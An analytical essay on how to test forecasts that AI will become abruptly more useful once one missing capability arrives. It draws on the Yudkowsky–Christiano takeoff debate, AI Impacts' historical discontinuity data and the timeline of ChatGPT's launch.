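# Testing missing-piece forecasts about AI: dating a capability's arrival and measuring what it changed

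## The missing-piece argument and what a test of it needs

A missing-piece forecast is a prediction that artificial intelligence (AI) will become abruptly more useful once developers supply one capability it lacks. Forecasters have proposed several candidates, including lasting memory, learning on the job and action in the physical world. These forecasts rest on the view that capabilities are complements, meaning that each is worth more when the others are present, so a system that lacks one is nearly useless and becomes very useful as soon as developers add it. If so, years of steady technical progress could leave ordinary work almost unchanged until a single added capability transformed it.

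Gradualists instead expect usefulness to rise roughly in step with the technology, because people work around whatever is missing and because poor versions of a capability usually come before good ones. The blogger Scott Alexander, in *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* (2022), explains why the difference matters in practice. A gradual rise gives governments and firms time to see what is coming and to experiment with weaker systems. If the rise is sudden, they have to do most of their preparation beforehand, without seeing what is coming.

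### The last gear

In *Hard Takeoff* (2008), Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of AI, noted that humans and chimpanzees share about 95% of their DNA, yet only humans build cities and reactors. He took this as a slight hint that general intelligence resembles a machine that becomes far more powerful when it gets its last gear. He cautioned that the two species have been separated long enough for a long cascade of adaptations, none decisive on its own, and that evolution could not literally have built a working animal around a missing gear. Engineers can do something closer to that, since they can assemble most of a machine and wait for a part.

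The phrase now covers several arguments, which the wiki entry *Missing gear for intelligence* tries to separate. A "missing gear" is a small final piece with a large effect, while a "secret sauce" is a major conceptual breakthrough. The "payoff threshold" argument is the most general, because it assumes only that usefulness changes sharply when a system crosses some line, whatever the final piece is like. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* illustrates the threshold with boats. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is roughly AI that can do the full range of human intellectual work.) Shipwrights may improve their boats a little every year, but a trader gains little until a boat can reach the next island.

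In 2021 Yudkowsky debated the question in a long written exchange with Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who had made the gradualist case in a 2018 essay, *Takeoff Speeds*. A reader of the exchange illustrated the disagreement with a steam locomotive. If an important valve is missing, the locomotive goes only as fast as people can push it, perhaps 1 km/h. Once the valve is fitted, it accelerates to 100 km/h without ever cruising at 20. In this comparison, Yudkowsky's view is that a system with 95% of what AGI needs is like the locomotive without the valve, while Christiano's is that such a system exists and does some measurable fraction of the work, whether 80% or 2%.

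Steam is an awkward example for the sudden view, as readers pointed out at the time. The first steam engines were weak and inefficient, and their owners used them as pumps. Savery, Newcomen and Watt each improved on earlier work, and it took a long time before an engine could move its own weight. The locomotive picture describes what happens when someone removes a part from a finished design, but it doesn't show that the design came together that way. Defenders of the sudden view answer with the atomic bomb. The first bombs were crude compared with later ones but still destroyed cities, because physics fixes how much energy a chain reaction releases, however primitive the device.

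Michael Kremer's O-ring theory of 1993 is economists' formal version of the same idea. Named after the seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle *Challenger*, it treats production as a series of tasks whose qualities multiply, so doing one task badly spoils the rest. *O-Ring Automation* (Gans and Goldfarb, 2026) applies the theory to machines that take over tasks from workers. It finds that automating one task changes the return to automating the others. It also finds that firms may have to adopt automation in bundles even when its quality improves smoothly, so adoption can jump without a jump in the technology.

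Ethan Mollick, a business professor who writes about using AI, makes a less theoretical version of the argument in *The Shape of AI* (2025). He borrows the term "reverse salient" from the historian Thomas Hughes for the one technical or social problem that holds back a whole system. His example is presentation slides. Language models could already read a book and summarize it well, but they had to build slides by writing code, and the results were dull. Then Google released Nano Banana Pro, an image model that could draw an entire slide with correct text, and the older abilities became usable for a new kind of work. Mollick expects more sudden advances like this. The slides illustrate the argument well, but he doesn't count the hours saved or decks made, so we can't tell from the example how large the advance was.

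### Five components

Some arithmetic makes the claim easier to inspect. Take a job with five components, such as processing an invoice: read it, match it to an order, check the amount, choose the right account, and enter it in the firm's books. Suppose the job succeeds only if every component does, and that failures are independent. The chance of success is then the product of the five reliabilities. Let a machine manage the first four at 0.9 each and the last at 0.05:

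0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.05 = 0.033

It finishes about one invoice in thirty. Now raise the last component to 0.9 as well:

0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.59

The machine finishes more than half of them, an 18-fold rise from one change.

The example also shows why earlier progress could go unnoticed. Suppose that some years earlier, the first four components were at 0.5 each. With the fifth at 0.05, the whole machine succeeded 0.3% of the time. Raising all four to 0.9 took a great deal of engineering but brought the total to only 3.3%, an improvement too small to matter to customers. With a good fifth component in place from the start, the same engineering would have raised the total from about 6% to 59%.

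However, the multiplication alone doesn't make the rise sudden, because success is proportional to the reliability of the fifth component. If that component improves slowly, so does the whole machine. A jump requires either that the fifth component itself leaps from 0.05 to 0.9 or that the people using the machine have a threshold. For instance, if a firm will only install a machine that succeeds at least half the time, the fifth component has to reach 0.76. A slight improvement past that figure may take the firm from processing no invoices by machine to processing all of them.

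### The gradualist reply

Gradualists object first to the picture of a machine working alone. Richard Ngo, an AI researcher who debated Yudkowsky in the same series of conversations, gave a general reason to expect few thresholds in AI's impact, which is that people will do whatever AI cannot. He and Yudkowsky discussed this at the level of whole industries. If science requires a hundred tasks and AI can do five, people do the other ninety-five. Later, AI does fifteen and people do eighty-five. Work speeds up as AI takes on more tasks, but there is no moment when machines take over from people.

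The invoice example gives a very different result on these terms. We assume that each component takes a person one hour and that people are as reliable as the good machine parts (0.9), and we ignore the cost of running the machine.

| | People do all five | Machine does four, a person does the fifth | Machine does all five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success rate of the job | 0.59 | 0.59 | 0.59 |
| Success rate of the machine alone | none | 0.033 | 0.59 |
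| Hours of labour per job | 5 | 1 | 0 |

The firm gets most of its benefit before the missing piece arrives, when labour falls from five hours to one. The piece then saves the last hour. On the day it arrives, a test of the machine alone shows an 18-fold improvement, but the firm's success rate does not change.

A study that Mollick describes fits the middle column well. Researchers used the language model GPT-4.1 to reproduce and update twelve Cochrane reviews, the large surveys of evidence that medicine relies on. They did in two days what would traditionally have taken about twelve work-years. The model could not open supplementary files or email authors for unpublished data, so a person had to handle those cases, which accounted for under 1% of the errors. Adding those two abilities would make the process fully automatic, but it could hardly save as much labour as the incomplete system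 already had.

A person can't always fill the gap, and the table leaves out some of the limits. AI Impacts, which on balance finds the case for a jump weak, concedes that a person cannot lend every ability to a machine. If a computer reacts very fast but cannot drive safely, its reactions can't be combined with a human's steering. Handing work back and forth also takes time. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (2026), a theoretical paper on AI in workflows, finds that the gains from automation depend on how tasks are arranged as well as on how many of them AI can do. If each hand-off in the invoice job takes half an hour, having a person do the last component takes an hour and a half in total. If that component is in the middle, with a hand-off on either side, the total is two hours, and the missing piece saves twice as much time as the table suggests.

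The last hour may also matter more than its size implies. If a firm has plenty of machines but few trained staff, its staff can complete only one invoice an hour, and no longer needing them removes that limit. Alexander's account of Christiano's position includes a reply to this. It treats AI research as the product of human and machine labour together. As the machines improve, each breakthrough needs less human time, and it will need a thousandth of an hour before it needs none. By then the limit is so high that removing it changes little. This reply works if the human share shrinks smoothly towards zero, but it works less well if the share stays at one hour in five for years and then vanishes.

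In Gans and Goldfarb's model, however, a worker relieved of four tasks spends the freed time on the fifth and does it better. If the clerk's reliability on that fifth task rises from 0.9 to 0.98, the job succeeds 64% of the time, and handing the task to a machine with a reliability of 0.9 would slightly lower that rate.

The gradualists' other main objection is that the missing piece may itself arrive in stages. *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?* argues, using the standard example of guns, that most technologies consist of many smaller innovations and that engineers can usually get a fair result without some of them. Early guns were worse than crossbows in several respects, and were followed in turn by the arquebus, the musket and the rifle. If the fifth component improves once a year in the same way, from 0.05 to 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.75 and finally 0.9, the machine's success rate goes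 from 3% to 13%, 26%, 39%, 49% and 59%. The total rise is still 18-fold, but it takes five years, and the last improvement raises the success rate by a fifth.

Money should make this pattern more common. AI Impacts imagines that a gun would become a hundred times more useful if its bullets went just over 500 metres per second. Manufacturers whose guns reached only 100 metres per second would spend heavily to get there, up to nearly a hundred times the old cost. Bullet speed might jump when they succeeded, but value for money would not, because the new gun would be so expensive. Christiano similarly argues that evolution did not select chimpanzees for science or toolmaking, so a small change could have large effects on those abilities. Alexander compares this to a company that designs superb products for years without a sales department, then opens one. Its sales explode only because its managers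 had neglected an obvious need, whereas AI companies are not careless about making their products useful.

Yudkowsky rejected most of this, arguing that a precursor with 19 of the 20 necessary insights need not produce 95% of the result. The prototypes the Wright brothers built before the Flyer were not aircraft that flew 80% slower. Nobody launched a cryptocurrency a year before Bitcoin with nearly all of its ideas and a tenth of its transactions. AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for predicting protein shapes, was not good enough to start replacing other methods until its second version, AlphaFold 2. Yudkowsky argued that someone can nearly always find a smooth trend in the history afterwards, but the world may still experience a jump.

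These examples show that a close precursor can have a negligible effect, but not how often that happens, since Yudkowsky picked them for the purpose and some have special explanations. *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?* attributes the suddenness of flight mostly to how few people were working on it, and treats nuclear weapons as the purer case, because they physically cannot work until every part is in place. Ngo raised the harder question of why other species lack even the beginnings of culture in *Are there simple changes to chimps (or other animals)*. Evolution may have overlooked a simple improvement, or a little culture may be of little use to an animal until its other abilities are close to human. If the second is true, investment does not make progress more gradual, because the intermediate stages produce nothing worth selling.

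Yudkowsky told Ngo that before AGI there would be money in industries that are "mostly human plus one thing", and that people would take the money and attempt nothing more ambitious. This was partly why he expected little effect on economic output before AGI. The two sides are therefore closer than they look, since neither would expect much of a jump from a part that only relieves a person of one task in five. They disagree about what happens when a system no longer needs the person for anything, and about how close useful intermediate systems come to that point.

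### What a test needs

Alexander reports that Yudkowsky and Christiano spent most of their live discussion looking for a prediction on which they differed. This was hard because both expected fairly steady growth for some time, and the futures they expected would look alike until very late. A missing-piece forecast is easier to check because it is about a particular capability, which may arrive within a few years, and a visible change that is expected to follow. Testing it requires a date for the capability's arrival, a measure of usefulness, an estimate of what would have happened anyway, and a result that would count as failure.

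A capability's arrival date depends on how arrival is defined. It can be the date of the first demonstration, which is the earliest published evidence that some system can do the thing at all. It can be the day some system reaches a reliability threshold, a success rate fixed in advance at which the capability counts as usable. It can also be the start of public availability, when ordinary customers can use the capability. The choice of definition can decide the result of the test. In the five-year path above, an analyst who dates the fifth component from its first modest success, at 0.2, finds that the machine became four times as reliable in the year of arrival. An analyst who waits for 0.9 finds an improvement of 20% from the same data.

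Six main outcome measures are used for usefulness, and some measure the technology more directly than others. A benchmark is a fixed set of test problems that makes systems easy to compare but may reveal little about anyone's work. Task completion measures whether a system finishes a realistic piece of work, or how long a piece it can finish. In a randomized trial, researchers randomly assign people or tasks to work with or without AI and compare speed or quality. Adoption is how many people or firms use a system and how much they use it. Revenue is what customers pay for it. Productivity is output per unit of input, usually per hour worked, in a firm or a whole economy.

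*What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff* makes a related distinction between how fast AI's capabilities improve and how fast its impact on some domain grows, which depends much more on deployment decisions. A forecast about usefulness can therefore be wrong about adoption or productivity even if the capability does everything its developers hoped. The reverse also happens. When Alexander's readers argued about the language model GPT-3, one showed that it had roughly continued an existing trend in predicting text. Another, the writer Gwern Branwen, replied that no one could have known from that trend which score would turn a toy into something useful.

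Narrow measures can also mislead because anything new looks like an infinite leap on a measure invented for it. AI Impacts gives the example of Xootr scooters. On the first day of production, the number of Xootr scooters in the world went from zero to one, but the total number of scooters hardly changed. Likewise, "invoices processed with no human help" may rise sharply from almost nothing while "invoices processed per employee" rises slowly. A fair test uses a measure that people cared about and recorded before the missing piece arrived.

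The counterfactual is what the measure would have been if the capability had not arrived. Most analysts estimate it by extending the earlier trend, which takes judgement because the same points may fit a straight line or an exponential. AI Impacts then expresses the size of a break from the trend in years of progress at the earlier rate, as it has done for past technologies. A randomized trial avoids extrapolation by having a comparison group. Either way, the comparison has to include workarounds, because when a machine has only four of the five parts, a person usually does the work of the fifth.

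A break from the counterfactual can be a level jump or a slope change. A level jump is a one-time rise above the earlier trend, after which growth continues at the old rate. A slope change is a lasting change in the growth rate. Suppose a measure stands at 10 and has been growing by 20% a year. A 50% level jump raises it to 15 at once, and it then keeps growing at 20%. A slope change leaves it at 10 but raises its growth to 40%. After one year, the measure would be 12 on the old trend, 18 with the level jump and 14 with the slope change. After three years, the figures are 17.3, 25.9 and 27.4. The slope change therefore has the smaller effect after one year but the larger effect after three. "Abruptly more useful" most naturally means a level jump, but forecasters do not always say which they mean.

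The forecast therefore needs a size and a deadline before the capability arrives. Christiano's careful prediction of gradual change is that world output will double over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. This has a clear measure and a clear condition for refutation but no calendar date, and it cannot fail until growth becomes extraordinary. Yudkowsky and Christiano later found a dated question, whether an AI would win the International Mathematical Olympiad, and gave it somewhat different odds. But the question's link to their argument was weak, and even Alexander, who had followed the debate closely, admitted to not having worked out how the bet bore on it.

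A usable forecast for the invoice machine might be that, within twelve months of public availability, firms that buy the complete machine will process at least twice as many invoices per employee as the trend of the previous three years implies. Anything less would count as a failure. The forecast should give the size of the improvement as an absolute figure as well as a ratio. If the job turns out to have an unlisted sixth component, which the machine manages one time in twenty, supplying the fifth still makes the machine 18 times more reliable, but only from 0.16% to 3%, and no firm will buy it. The forecaster may then say that the theory was right and another piece is missing. That may well be true, but the forecast about the fifth piece still failed.

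## Past technologies: measuring a jump in years of earlier progress

AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, spent several years searching the history of technology for sudden jumps. Its researchers wanted to know how often these had happened, since abrupt progress in AI would be less surprising if ships, bridges and explosives had often progressed abruptly too.

### From a trend to a number of years

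The researchers collected about ninety suggestions, according to AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation*. They asked on Facebook and Quora, searched for images of abrupt graphs and offered cash for examples, between $50 and $500 each according to Discover magazine. They then chose metrics, and their choices depended heavily on what historical data they could find. For the cotton gin, which removes seeds from cotton, they could have used the weight cleaned per worker per day, the cost of cleaning, the number of injuries or the number of gins in use. They avoided metrics that jump for trivial reasons, such as the number of live fish in Times Square.

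For each new record, they worked out the earlier rate of progress. They usually treated the trend as linear (the same amount every year) or exponential (the same percentage every year), judging the fit by eye. The size of the jump is then:

years of jump = (new record − last record) ÷ earlier progress per year − years since the last record

In the project's illustration, a metric stands at 600 and has been rising by 2 a year. Five years later, a new invention raises it to 800. The 200-unit increase equals 100 years of progress at the earlier rate. Subtracting the five years that passed leaves a jump of 95 years. On an exponential trend, the same formula applies to the logarithms of the values. Because the formula subtracts elapsed time, a century of stagnation followed by a century's worth of progress all at once counts as no jump.

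AI Impacts counts jumps equal to ten or more years of earlier progress, and calls those of at least a hundred years "large". It calls a jump "robust" if a researcher judged that it clearly departed from an established trend. When a trend line is drawn through only a few scattered records, a new point may miss it just because the line fits poorly.

### What the search found

The updated version of AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015) covers 38 trends in about 21 areas. Twenty of the trends contained at least one jump equal to ten or more years of earlier progress. There were 88 such jumps, 39 of them large, but most came from short or erratic trends. Only ten events produced a jump that was both large and robust, and they affected 12 trends.

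*Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) describes the ten: the Pyramid of Djoser, the steamship *Great Eastern*, the first two transatlantic telegraph cables, the first non-stop flight across the Atlantic, the George Washington Bridge, the Paris Gun (a German long-range gun of the First World War), nuclear weapons, the intercontinental ballistic missile, and a superconductor that worked at far higher temperatures than its predecessors.

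The number of years can be a poor guide to how impressive a jump was, because it depends on how slow earlier progress had been. The Eiffel Tower was about 1.8 times as tall as the previous tallest structure, but because builders had added so little height since the pyramids, its jump equals roughly 10,000 years of earlier progress, more than the atomic bomb's. AI Impacts did not count this jump as robust. It shrinks to 54 years if only structures still standing at the time are counted, because some of the older record-holders had gone and the recent trend was steeper.

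Jumps also tended to come with lasting changes in the rate of progress. Fifteen of the trends had a sharp change in their growth rate, and in fourteen of these at least one such change coincided with a jump. The record temperature for superconductors, for example, rose by 0.41 degrees a year before the jump of 1987 and by 5.7 degrees a year after it. Grace describes the pattern as a quick observation that needs checking.

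### Nuclear weapons

The clearest jump is in explosive energy per unit of mass, which engineers express as the mass of TNT needed for the same explosion. In the project's data, gunpowder scores 0.5 in the year 800, and the best chemical explosive scores 1.85 in 1942. Explosives had therefore become 3.7 times as powerful in 1,142 years. Fat Man, the bomb the United States dropped on Nagasaki in 1945, scores about 4,500, or 2,432 times the previous record. On an exponential trend the calculation is:

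1,142 × ln(2,432) ÷ ln(3.7) − 3 ≈ 6,800 years

The ratio of the two logarithms is about six, so the bomb delivered about six times as much proportional progress as the previous eleven centuries. AI Impacts' *Effect of nuclear weapons on historic trends in explosives* rounds the result to seven thousand years of earlier progress. It attributes the jump more to the gap between chemical and nuclear energy than to the chain reaction. The calculation slightly understates the jump because it uses the mass of the whole bomb for Fat Man but only the mass of the explosive for the chemical figures.

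However, AI Impacts found no clear sign that the first nuclear bombs produced explosive energy more cheaply than TNT, and the data are too thin to measure a jump. In 2014 dollars, building one more early bomb cost about $335 million, or $16,800 per ton of TNT equivalent, while TNT cost about $10,400 per ton in 1920. Including the cost of the Manhattan Project, which developed the bomb, raises the nuclear figure to $111,000 per ton. A rough estimate for a 2013 American plan is $400 per ton, so large savings may have come later.

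The comparison is imperfect because the TNT price leaves out the casing and other parts of a conventional bomb, and the price of the early atomic bomb comes from an anecdote about an admiral and a pilot. *Were nuclear weapons cost-effective explosives?* (Grace 2015) also notes that one aircraft could deliver a nuclear weapon, whereas delivering the same energy in small bombs took many aircraft and crews, which seem to have cost far more than the bombs. The cost of delivering an explosion may therefore have fallen abruptly even though the cost of producing one did not.

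### Penicillin

Penicillin did not produce a jump of even ten years of progress in reducing American deaths from syphilis, although it is famous for defeating the disease. *Penicillin and historic syphilis trends* (AI Impacts, 2020) puts the largest departure from the trend at five years of progress, around 1940. Doctors first gave a patient penicillin in 1941, and in June 1942 the United States had enough of its own supply to treat ten people, so the steepest fall in deaths came before the drug could have caused it. A national campaign against syphilis that began in 1938 may explain part of the fall.

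Deaths depend on how quickly a drug reaches patients, so the researchers also looked at how well the treatment worked. The older treatment, a course of arsenic and bismuth lasting about a year, cured more than 90% of the patients who completed it. Early results for penicillin were around 85%, so it was no improvement on this metric.

However, perhaps only a quarter of patients completed the older course, which was long and toxic, while nearly all could complete penicillin's course of about eight days. If the two success rates are comparable, which AI Impacts did not check, the older treatment cured about 23% of those who started it and penicillin about 85%. The missing piece was a treatment that patients could tolerate, and its arrival would not show up in cure rates among those who finished. Even so, AI Impacts doubts that penicillin was a large jump in reducing the overall burden of treatment,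 because the earlier trend was already steep. The arsenic drug Salvarsan had been a huge advance over mercury as recently as 1910.

### Changing the baseline or the date

The choice between a linear and an exponential baseline can matter as much as the choice of metric. The table applies both baselines to the project's data for six of its ten large, robust jumps.

| Event and metric | Jump on a linear baseline (years) | Jump on an exponential baseline (years) | Baseline AI Impacts used |
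|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons, energy per unit of mass | 3.8 million | 6,800 | Exponential |
| *Great Eastern*, tonnage | 1,800 | 420 | Exponential |
| First non-stop Atlantic flight, speed | 350 | 100 | Linear |
| First intercontinental missile, speed across the Atlantic | 520 | 30 | Linear |
| Paris Gun, altitude reached | 230 | 60 | Linear |
| Second Atlantic telegraph cable, message speed | 1,330 | 12 | Linear |

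Nuclear weapons are a large jump either way. But if exponential baselines were used for all ten events, five would be jumps of less than a century, including the bridge and the superconductor, and the flight would be just over a century. A third curve shrinks the *Great Eastern*'s jump even further. AI Impacts used warships as a stand-in for ships in general, and their size had been growing along something like a hyperbola, a curve that accelerates towards infinity at a fixed date. The *Great Eastern* was only 11 to 13 years ahead of that curve.

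The size of a jump also depends on which date counts as the technology's arrival. The first Atlantic cable, laid in 1858, took over sixteen hours to send a message from Queen Victoria and failed within weeks. A permanent cable followed in 1866. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in transatlantic message speed* counts both, with jumps of 2,085 years for the first and 1,335 years for the second, based on a 140-character message. If an analyst ignores the 1858 cable because it was barely usable, and extends the earlier steamship trend in a straight line to 1866, the permanent cable represents a jump of about 167,000 years. The 1866 jump is much smaller when the 1858 cable is counted because that cable makes the earlier trend much steeper.

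Aircraft show how a long series of small improvements can produce a jump. The Wright brothers' Flyer of 1903 could reach about 30 miles an hour. If it had also had the range to cross the Atlantic, it would have been only about six years ahead of the ocean liners, too little to count as a jump. But aircraft could not cross without stopping until 1919, after sixteen years of improvements in speed. All of those improvements then entered the transatlantic speed record at once, because the aircraft that made the crossing was about four times as fast as the best liner. This is an example of the payoff-threshold argument, with range as the missing piece.

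Grace thinks observers could have predicted a similar jump from missiles. A ballistic missile is unpowered for most of its flight, so it must travel at about 7,000 knots to cross the ocean. Anyone who knew this and saw rockets improving faster than aircraft could have forecast that delivery speed would jump once a rocket had the range.

### Objections to the dataset

AI Impacts went looking for jumps, and even paid people to suggest them, which it agrees skews the results. It describes its figures as a loose upper bound on how often jumps occur in similar trends, and says it aimed to learn how easy jumps are to find and when they happen. The finding that 32% of trends contained a large, robust jump is therefore not an estimate of how likely a randomly chosen technology is to have one.

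Nuño Sempere's *A prior for technological discontinuities* tries to supply such an estimate. Sempere took 50 technologies from a Wikipedia list that wasn't compiled with jumps in mind, read briefly about each, and judged that 12 had a big jump. Guessing that a third of these would hold up under closer study, Sempere estimated that roughly 10% of technologies have a large, robust jump at some point. Using the list reduces the selection problem, but the judgments rely on quick impressions. In a reply to the post, someone involved in the AI Impacts work reported that the project had studied eight of the same technologies. Sempere had rated seven of the eight as plausibly having big jumps, while the project found jumps in three. Sempere took three in eight as rough support for the one-third guess, though eight cases are weak evidence.

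Sparse data are another weakness. Two little-known cotton gins, from 1747 and 1788, each appear to be more than a thousand years ahead of the trend, while Eli Whitney's gin of 1793 is only 10 to 25 years ahead. AI Impacts suspects that the earlier jumps come from missing records. Modern data can be sparse too. The image-labelling contest that the neural network AlexNet won in 2012 had only two previous years of results. AlexNet cut the error rate to 16.4%, when no earlier entrant had got below 25%. AI Impacts' *Effect of AlexNet on historic trends in image recognition* gives it a jump of three, four or six years, depending on how one transforms the error rate.

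The project's main protection against poor data is its "robust" label, which depends on one researcher's judgement. For explosives, gaps in the record probably matter little, because all the early explosives had similar power. Grace expected further work to correct many details, but would have been surprised if the list of ten gained or lost more than three events. According to a 2023 note, AI Impacts' *Historic trends in telecommunications performance* (2020) contains uncorrected mistakes, which probably do not affect its finding of smooth progress.

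The most serious objection to missing-piece forecasts is that a technical jump may do little for anyone. The *Great Eastern* weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship, but its holds were never full and it ran at a loss for years. The Paris Gun was too inaccurate to hit anything smaller than a city. The project's totals fit this pattern. The 16 trends that tracked a single feature of a product, such as a ship's size, averaged 4.6 jumps each, while the other 22 averaged 0.7. Six trends came closer to measuring how well a product served its purpose, and none of them had a large jump, although six is a small sample.

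Grace gives much the same explanation as the gradualists, that people put effort into improving whatever they care about most. Grace also considered a second explanation, that people take up a project as soon as it becomes worthwhile, so no project is ever suddenly worth much more than it costs. The atomic bomb doesn't fit this second explanation well, because a few years before its use even physicists generally thought such a weapon impossible, so nobody had weighed the cost and decided to wait.

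One critic of Sempere's post complained, much as Yudkowsky had, that hindsight can find a smooth trend behind a change that took the world by surprise. Sempere replied with the example of radar. It improved over several versions during the Second World War, but so quickly that German submarines became much less effective, so Sempere classed it as a big jump. Grace argues for smooth measures on more practical grounds. They are the ones a forecaster can extrapolate, so finding them in advance is a way to avoid being surprised.

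## ChatGPT: a capability shown in the laboratory months before the public used it

When OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, some of its customers had already been using models trained to follow plain instructions for almost two years. OpenAI had not pitched its earlier language models to the public, and two months after ChatGPT's release, tens of millions of people had tried it. The release looks like the clearest recent case of AI becoming abruptly more useful, but as with the Atlantic cable, the result of a test depends on which date counts as the capability's arrival.

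### From GPT-3 to ChatGPT

| Date | Step | What was new |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | GPT-3 | Broad abilities, for users who wrote careful prompts |
| January 2021 | Early InstructGPT models, in beta | Training on people's example answers |
| 27 January 2022 | InstructGPT becomes the default for developers | Instruction following as the standard service |
| Early 2022 | First GPT-3.5 model finishes training | Better language and code |
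| August 2022 | GPT-4 finishes training, unreleased | A much stronger model |
| 30 November 2022 | ChatGPT | Training on dialogue, a chat window, free public access |

OpenAI trained GPT-3 to predict the next word of internet text, so it continued a passage rather than answering a request. John Schulman, who led the creation of ChatGPT, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that users had to set up a good prompt with examples, and that the model might respond to a bare question with more questions. Developers used the model through an application programming interface (API), which let them build it into their own software.

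In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) trained GPT-3 in three stages to make it easier to direct. They first trained it to imitate good answers that about 40 contractors had written to prompts. The contractors then ranked several answers to the same prompt, and a second model learned from these rankings to score answers. The difference between two scores gave the log-odds that a person would prefer one answer to the other. Finally, they trained GPT-3 by trial and error to produce answers that scored well.

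The contractors preferred the answers of a tuned model with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. When both models had 175 billion, the contractors chose the tuned one 85% of the time. That figure fell to 71% when GPT-3 got a prompt with examples, which two of the researchers had each spent an hour trying to perfect. The 71% figure is the better estimate of what the new training added, because skilled customers already knew to put examples in their prompts.

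The tuned models showed no such improvement on standard benchmarks. They at first did worse than GPT-3 on several academic tests, and the researchers recovered most of the loss by mixing some of the original training text back in. Ouyang and colleagues point out that academic tests favour tasks a computer can mark, such as classification and question answering. Those tasks made up only about 18% of customers' requests, while open-ended writing and brainstorming made up about 57%. The preference scores are also limited, because the contractors were judging answers to other people's requests and agreed with one another only about 73% of the time. They don't measure how much work an answer saved anyone.

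OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) describes the tuning as unlocking abilities that GPT-3 already had, which is an example of elicitation. The tuning took less than 2% of the computing power and data used in the original training.

OpenAI added conversation in ChatGPT by tuning a GPT-3.5 model on dialogues in which trainers wrote both the user's and the assistant's parts, according to its launch post (OpenAI, 2022). The post compares answers to a question about Christopher Columbus coming to the United States in 2015. InstructGPT's answer described Columbus as very excited to be there, while ChatGPT's included the fact that he had died in 1506. OpenAI chose this example, so it can't be used to measure how much the two models differ in general.

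It is unclear how much of ChatGPT was new. *The inside story of how ChatGPT was built* (Heaven, 2023) quotes Jan Leike, who led OpenAI's alignment team, as saying that the same basic models had been on the API for almost a year. Schulman added that standard benchmarks showed no substantial difference between the models. But the InstructGPT paper describes tuning GPT-3, and ChatGPT grew out of GPT-3.5, so the underlying model may also have improved. Even if it did, the public release did not coincide with a technical leap of similar size.

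### Why people came in November

Instruction following alone cannot explain the timing, since it had been the default for developers for ten months. A conversational format alone cannot explain it either, because Google had already published papers on two chatbots, Meena and LaMDA. Schulman remembered them as models for fun, which would take on a persona rather than help with someone's code. This fits the view that capabilities are complements, since ordinary people had trouble reaching a helpful model and had little reason to return to a chatbot that only played characters. It is weak evidence, though, because publishing a paper about a chatbot doesn't test whether the public would use it.

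The chat format also improved the model itself. Schulman told Patel that the earlier task of completing a text helpfully had confused the people writing the training data, but they had an intuitive sense of how a helpful robot should behave in conversation. Liam Fedus, another of ChatGPT's developers, told Heaven that the conversational data had a big positive effect. An analyst who credits everything except the benchmark scores to "the interface" would therefore miss a technical improvement.

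The best evidence on how much that improvement mattered is Schulman's guess that a chat window on an earlier instruction-following model would have come "decently close" to ChatGPT. But he meant a model released shortly before ChatGPT, probably davinci-003. VentureBeat's *OpenAI debuts ChatGPT and GPT-3.5 series as GPT-4 rumors fly* describes davinci-003 as the first model in its line trained with full reinforcement learning from human feedback, including the trial-and-error stage. Schulman also thought the earlier model's answers were less accurate than ChatGPT's and reflected its limits less well. His remark suggests that someone could have launched a similar product a little sooner, but it isn't evidence that the January 2022 model would have been good enough.

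The effect of price is harder to assess. ChatGPT was free to use, and OpenAI kept the free version when it introduced a $20 monthly subscription for faster, more reliable service in February 2023. Because the public never had to pay for ChatGPT, no before-and-after comparison can isolate the effect of free access.

ChatGPT's launch got little publicity. According to a press account quoted by the programmer Simon Willison (2023), many OpenAI employees did not notice it. Some of those who noticed placed bets on how many people would use the tool in its first week, and the highest guess was 100,000. ChatGPT reached a million users within five days. InstructGPT had press coverage on the day it became the default, in Axios' *An AI to follow instructions* (2022), but gained no comparable public following. Press attention at launch is therefore a poor explanation for ChatGPT's rapid uptake.

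Publicity from users is a better candidate. Schulman recalled a Twitter feed full of ChatGPT screenshots, and told Kara Manke of UC Berkeley that people learned how to use the chatbot by seeing what others did with it. This publicity resulted partly from the other changes, because screenshots bring in new users only if people can try the product themselves. Schulman also suggested that ChatGPT might have just passed a threshold by making few enough things up. That would be a payoff threshold of the kind described earlier, but nobody had specified it in advance.

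People who had used the chatbot before its release did not foresee the public's response. Schulman told Manke that 30 or 40 friends and family members had tested it and basically liked it, but nobody raved. Fedus told The Verge (2024) that he recalled about 10% of early testers using it every day, which would be three or four people if this was the same group. Staff were also less excited about ChatGPT because they had already seen GPT-4. When asked what was driving its popularity, Leike said the team didn't know.

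The *New York Times* reported that OpenAI released ChatGPT mainly to avoid being upstaged by other companies, according to a summary by Willison (2023). If so, public use jumped in November partly because of what rivals might do, and it would be a mistake to treat that date as a technical milestone when testing a forecast.

Easy access seems to have brought an existing ability into mass use, with some help from the dialogue training. It is impossible to say how much each contributed, because OpenAI changed nearly everything on the same day.

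### Where 100 million users came from

The most famous figure about ChatGPT, 100 million monthly active users in January 2023, is an estimate by the bank UBS, not OpenAI. Hu (2023) reported it in *ChatGPT sets record for fastest-growing user base*. UBS relied on Similarweb, a company that estimates website traffic. Urgent Communications' *ChatGPT may be fastest-growing app of all time, UBS Says* gives the underlying number as 123 million monthly unique visitors, up 116% in a month. That growth implies about 57 million in December, which matches the UBS estimate cited in ITIF's *OpenAI's ChatGPT User Base Has Grown Faster Than TikTok's or Instagram's* (2023).

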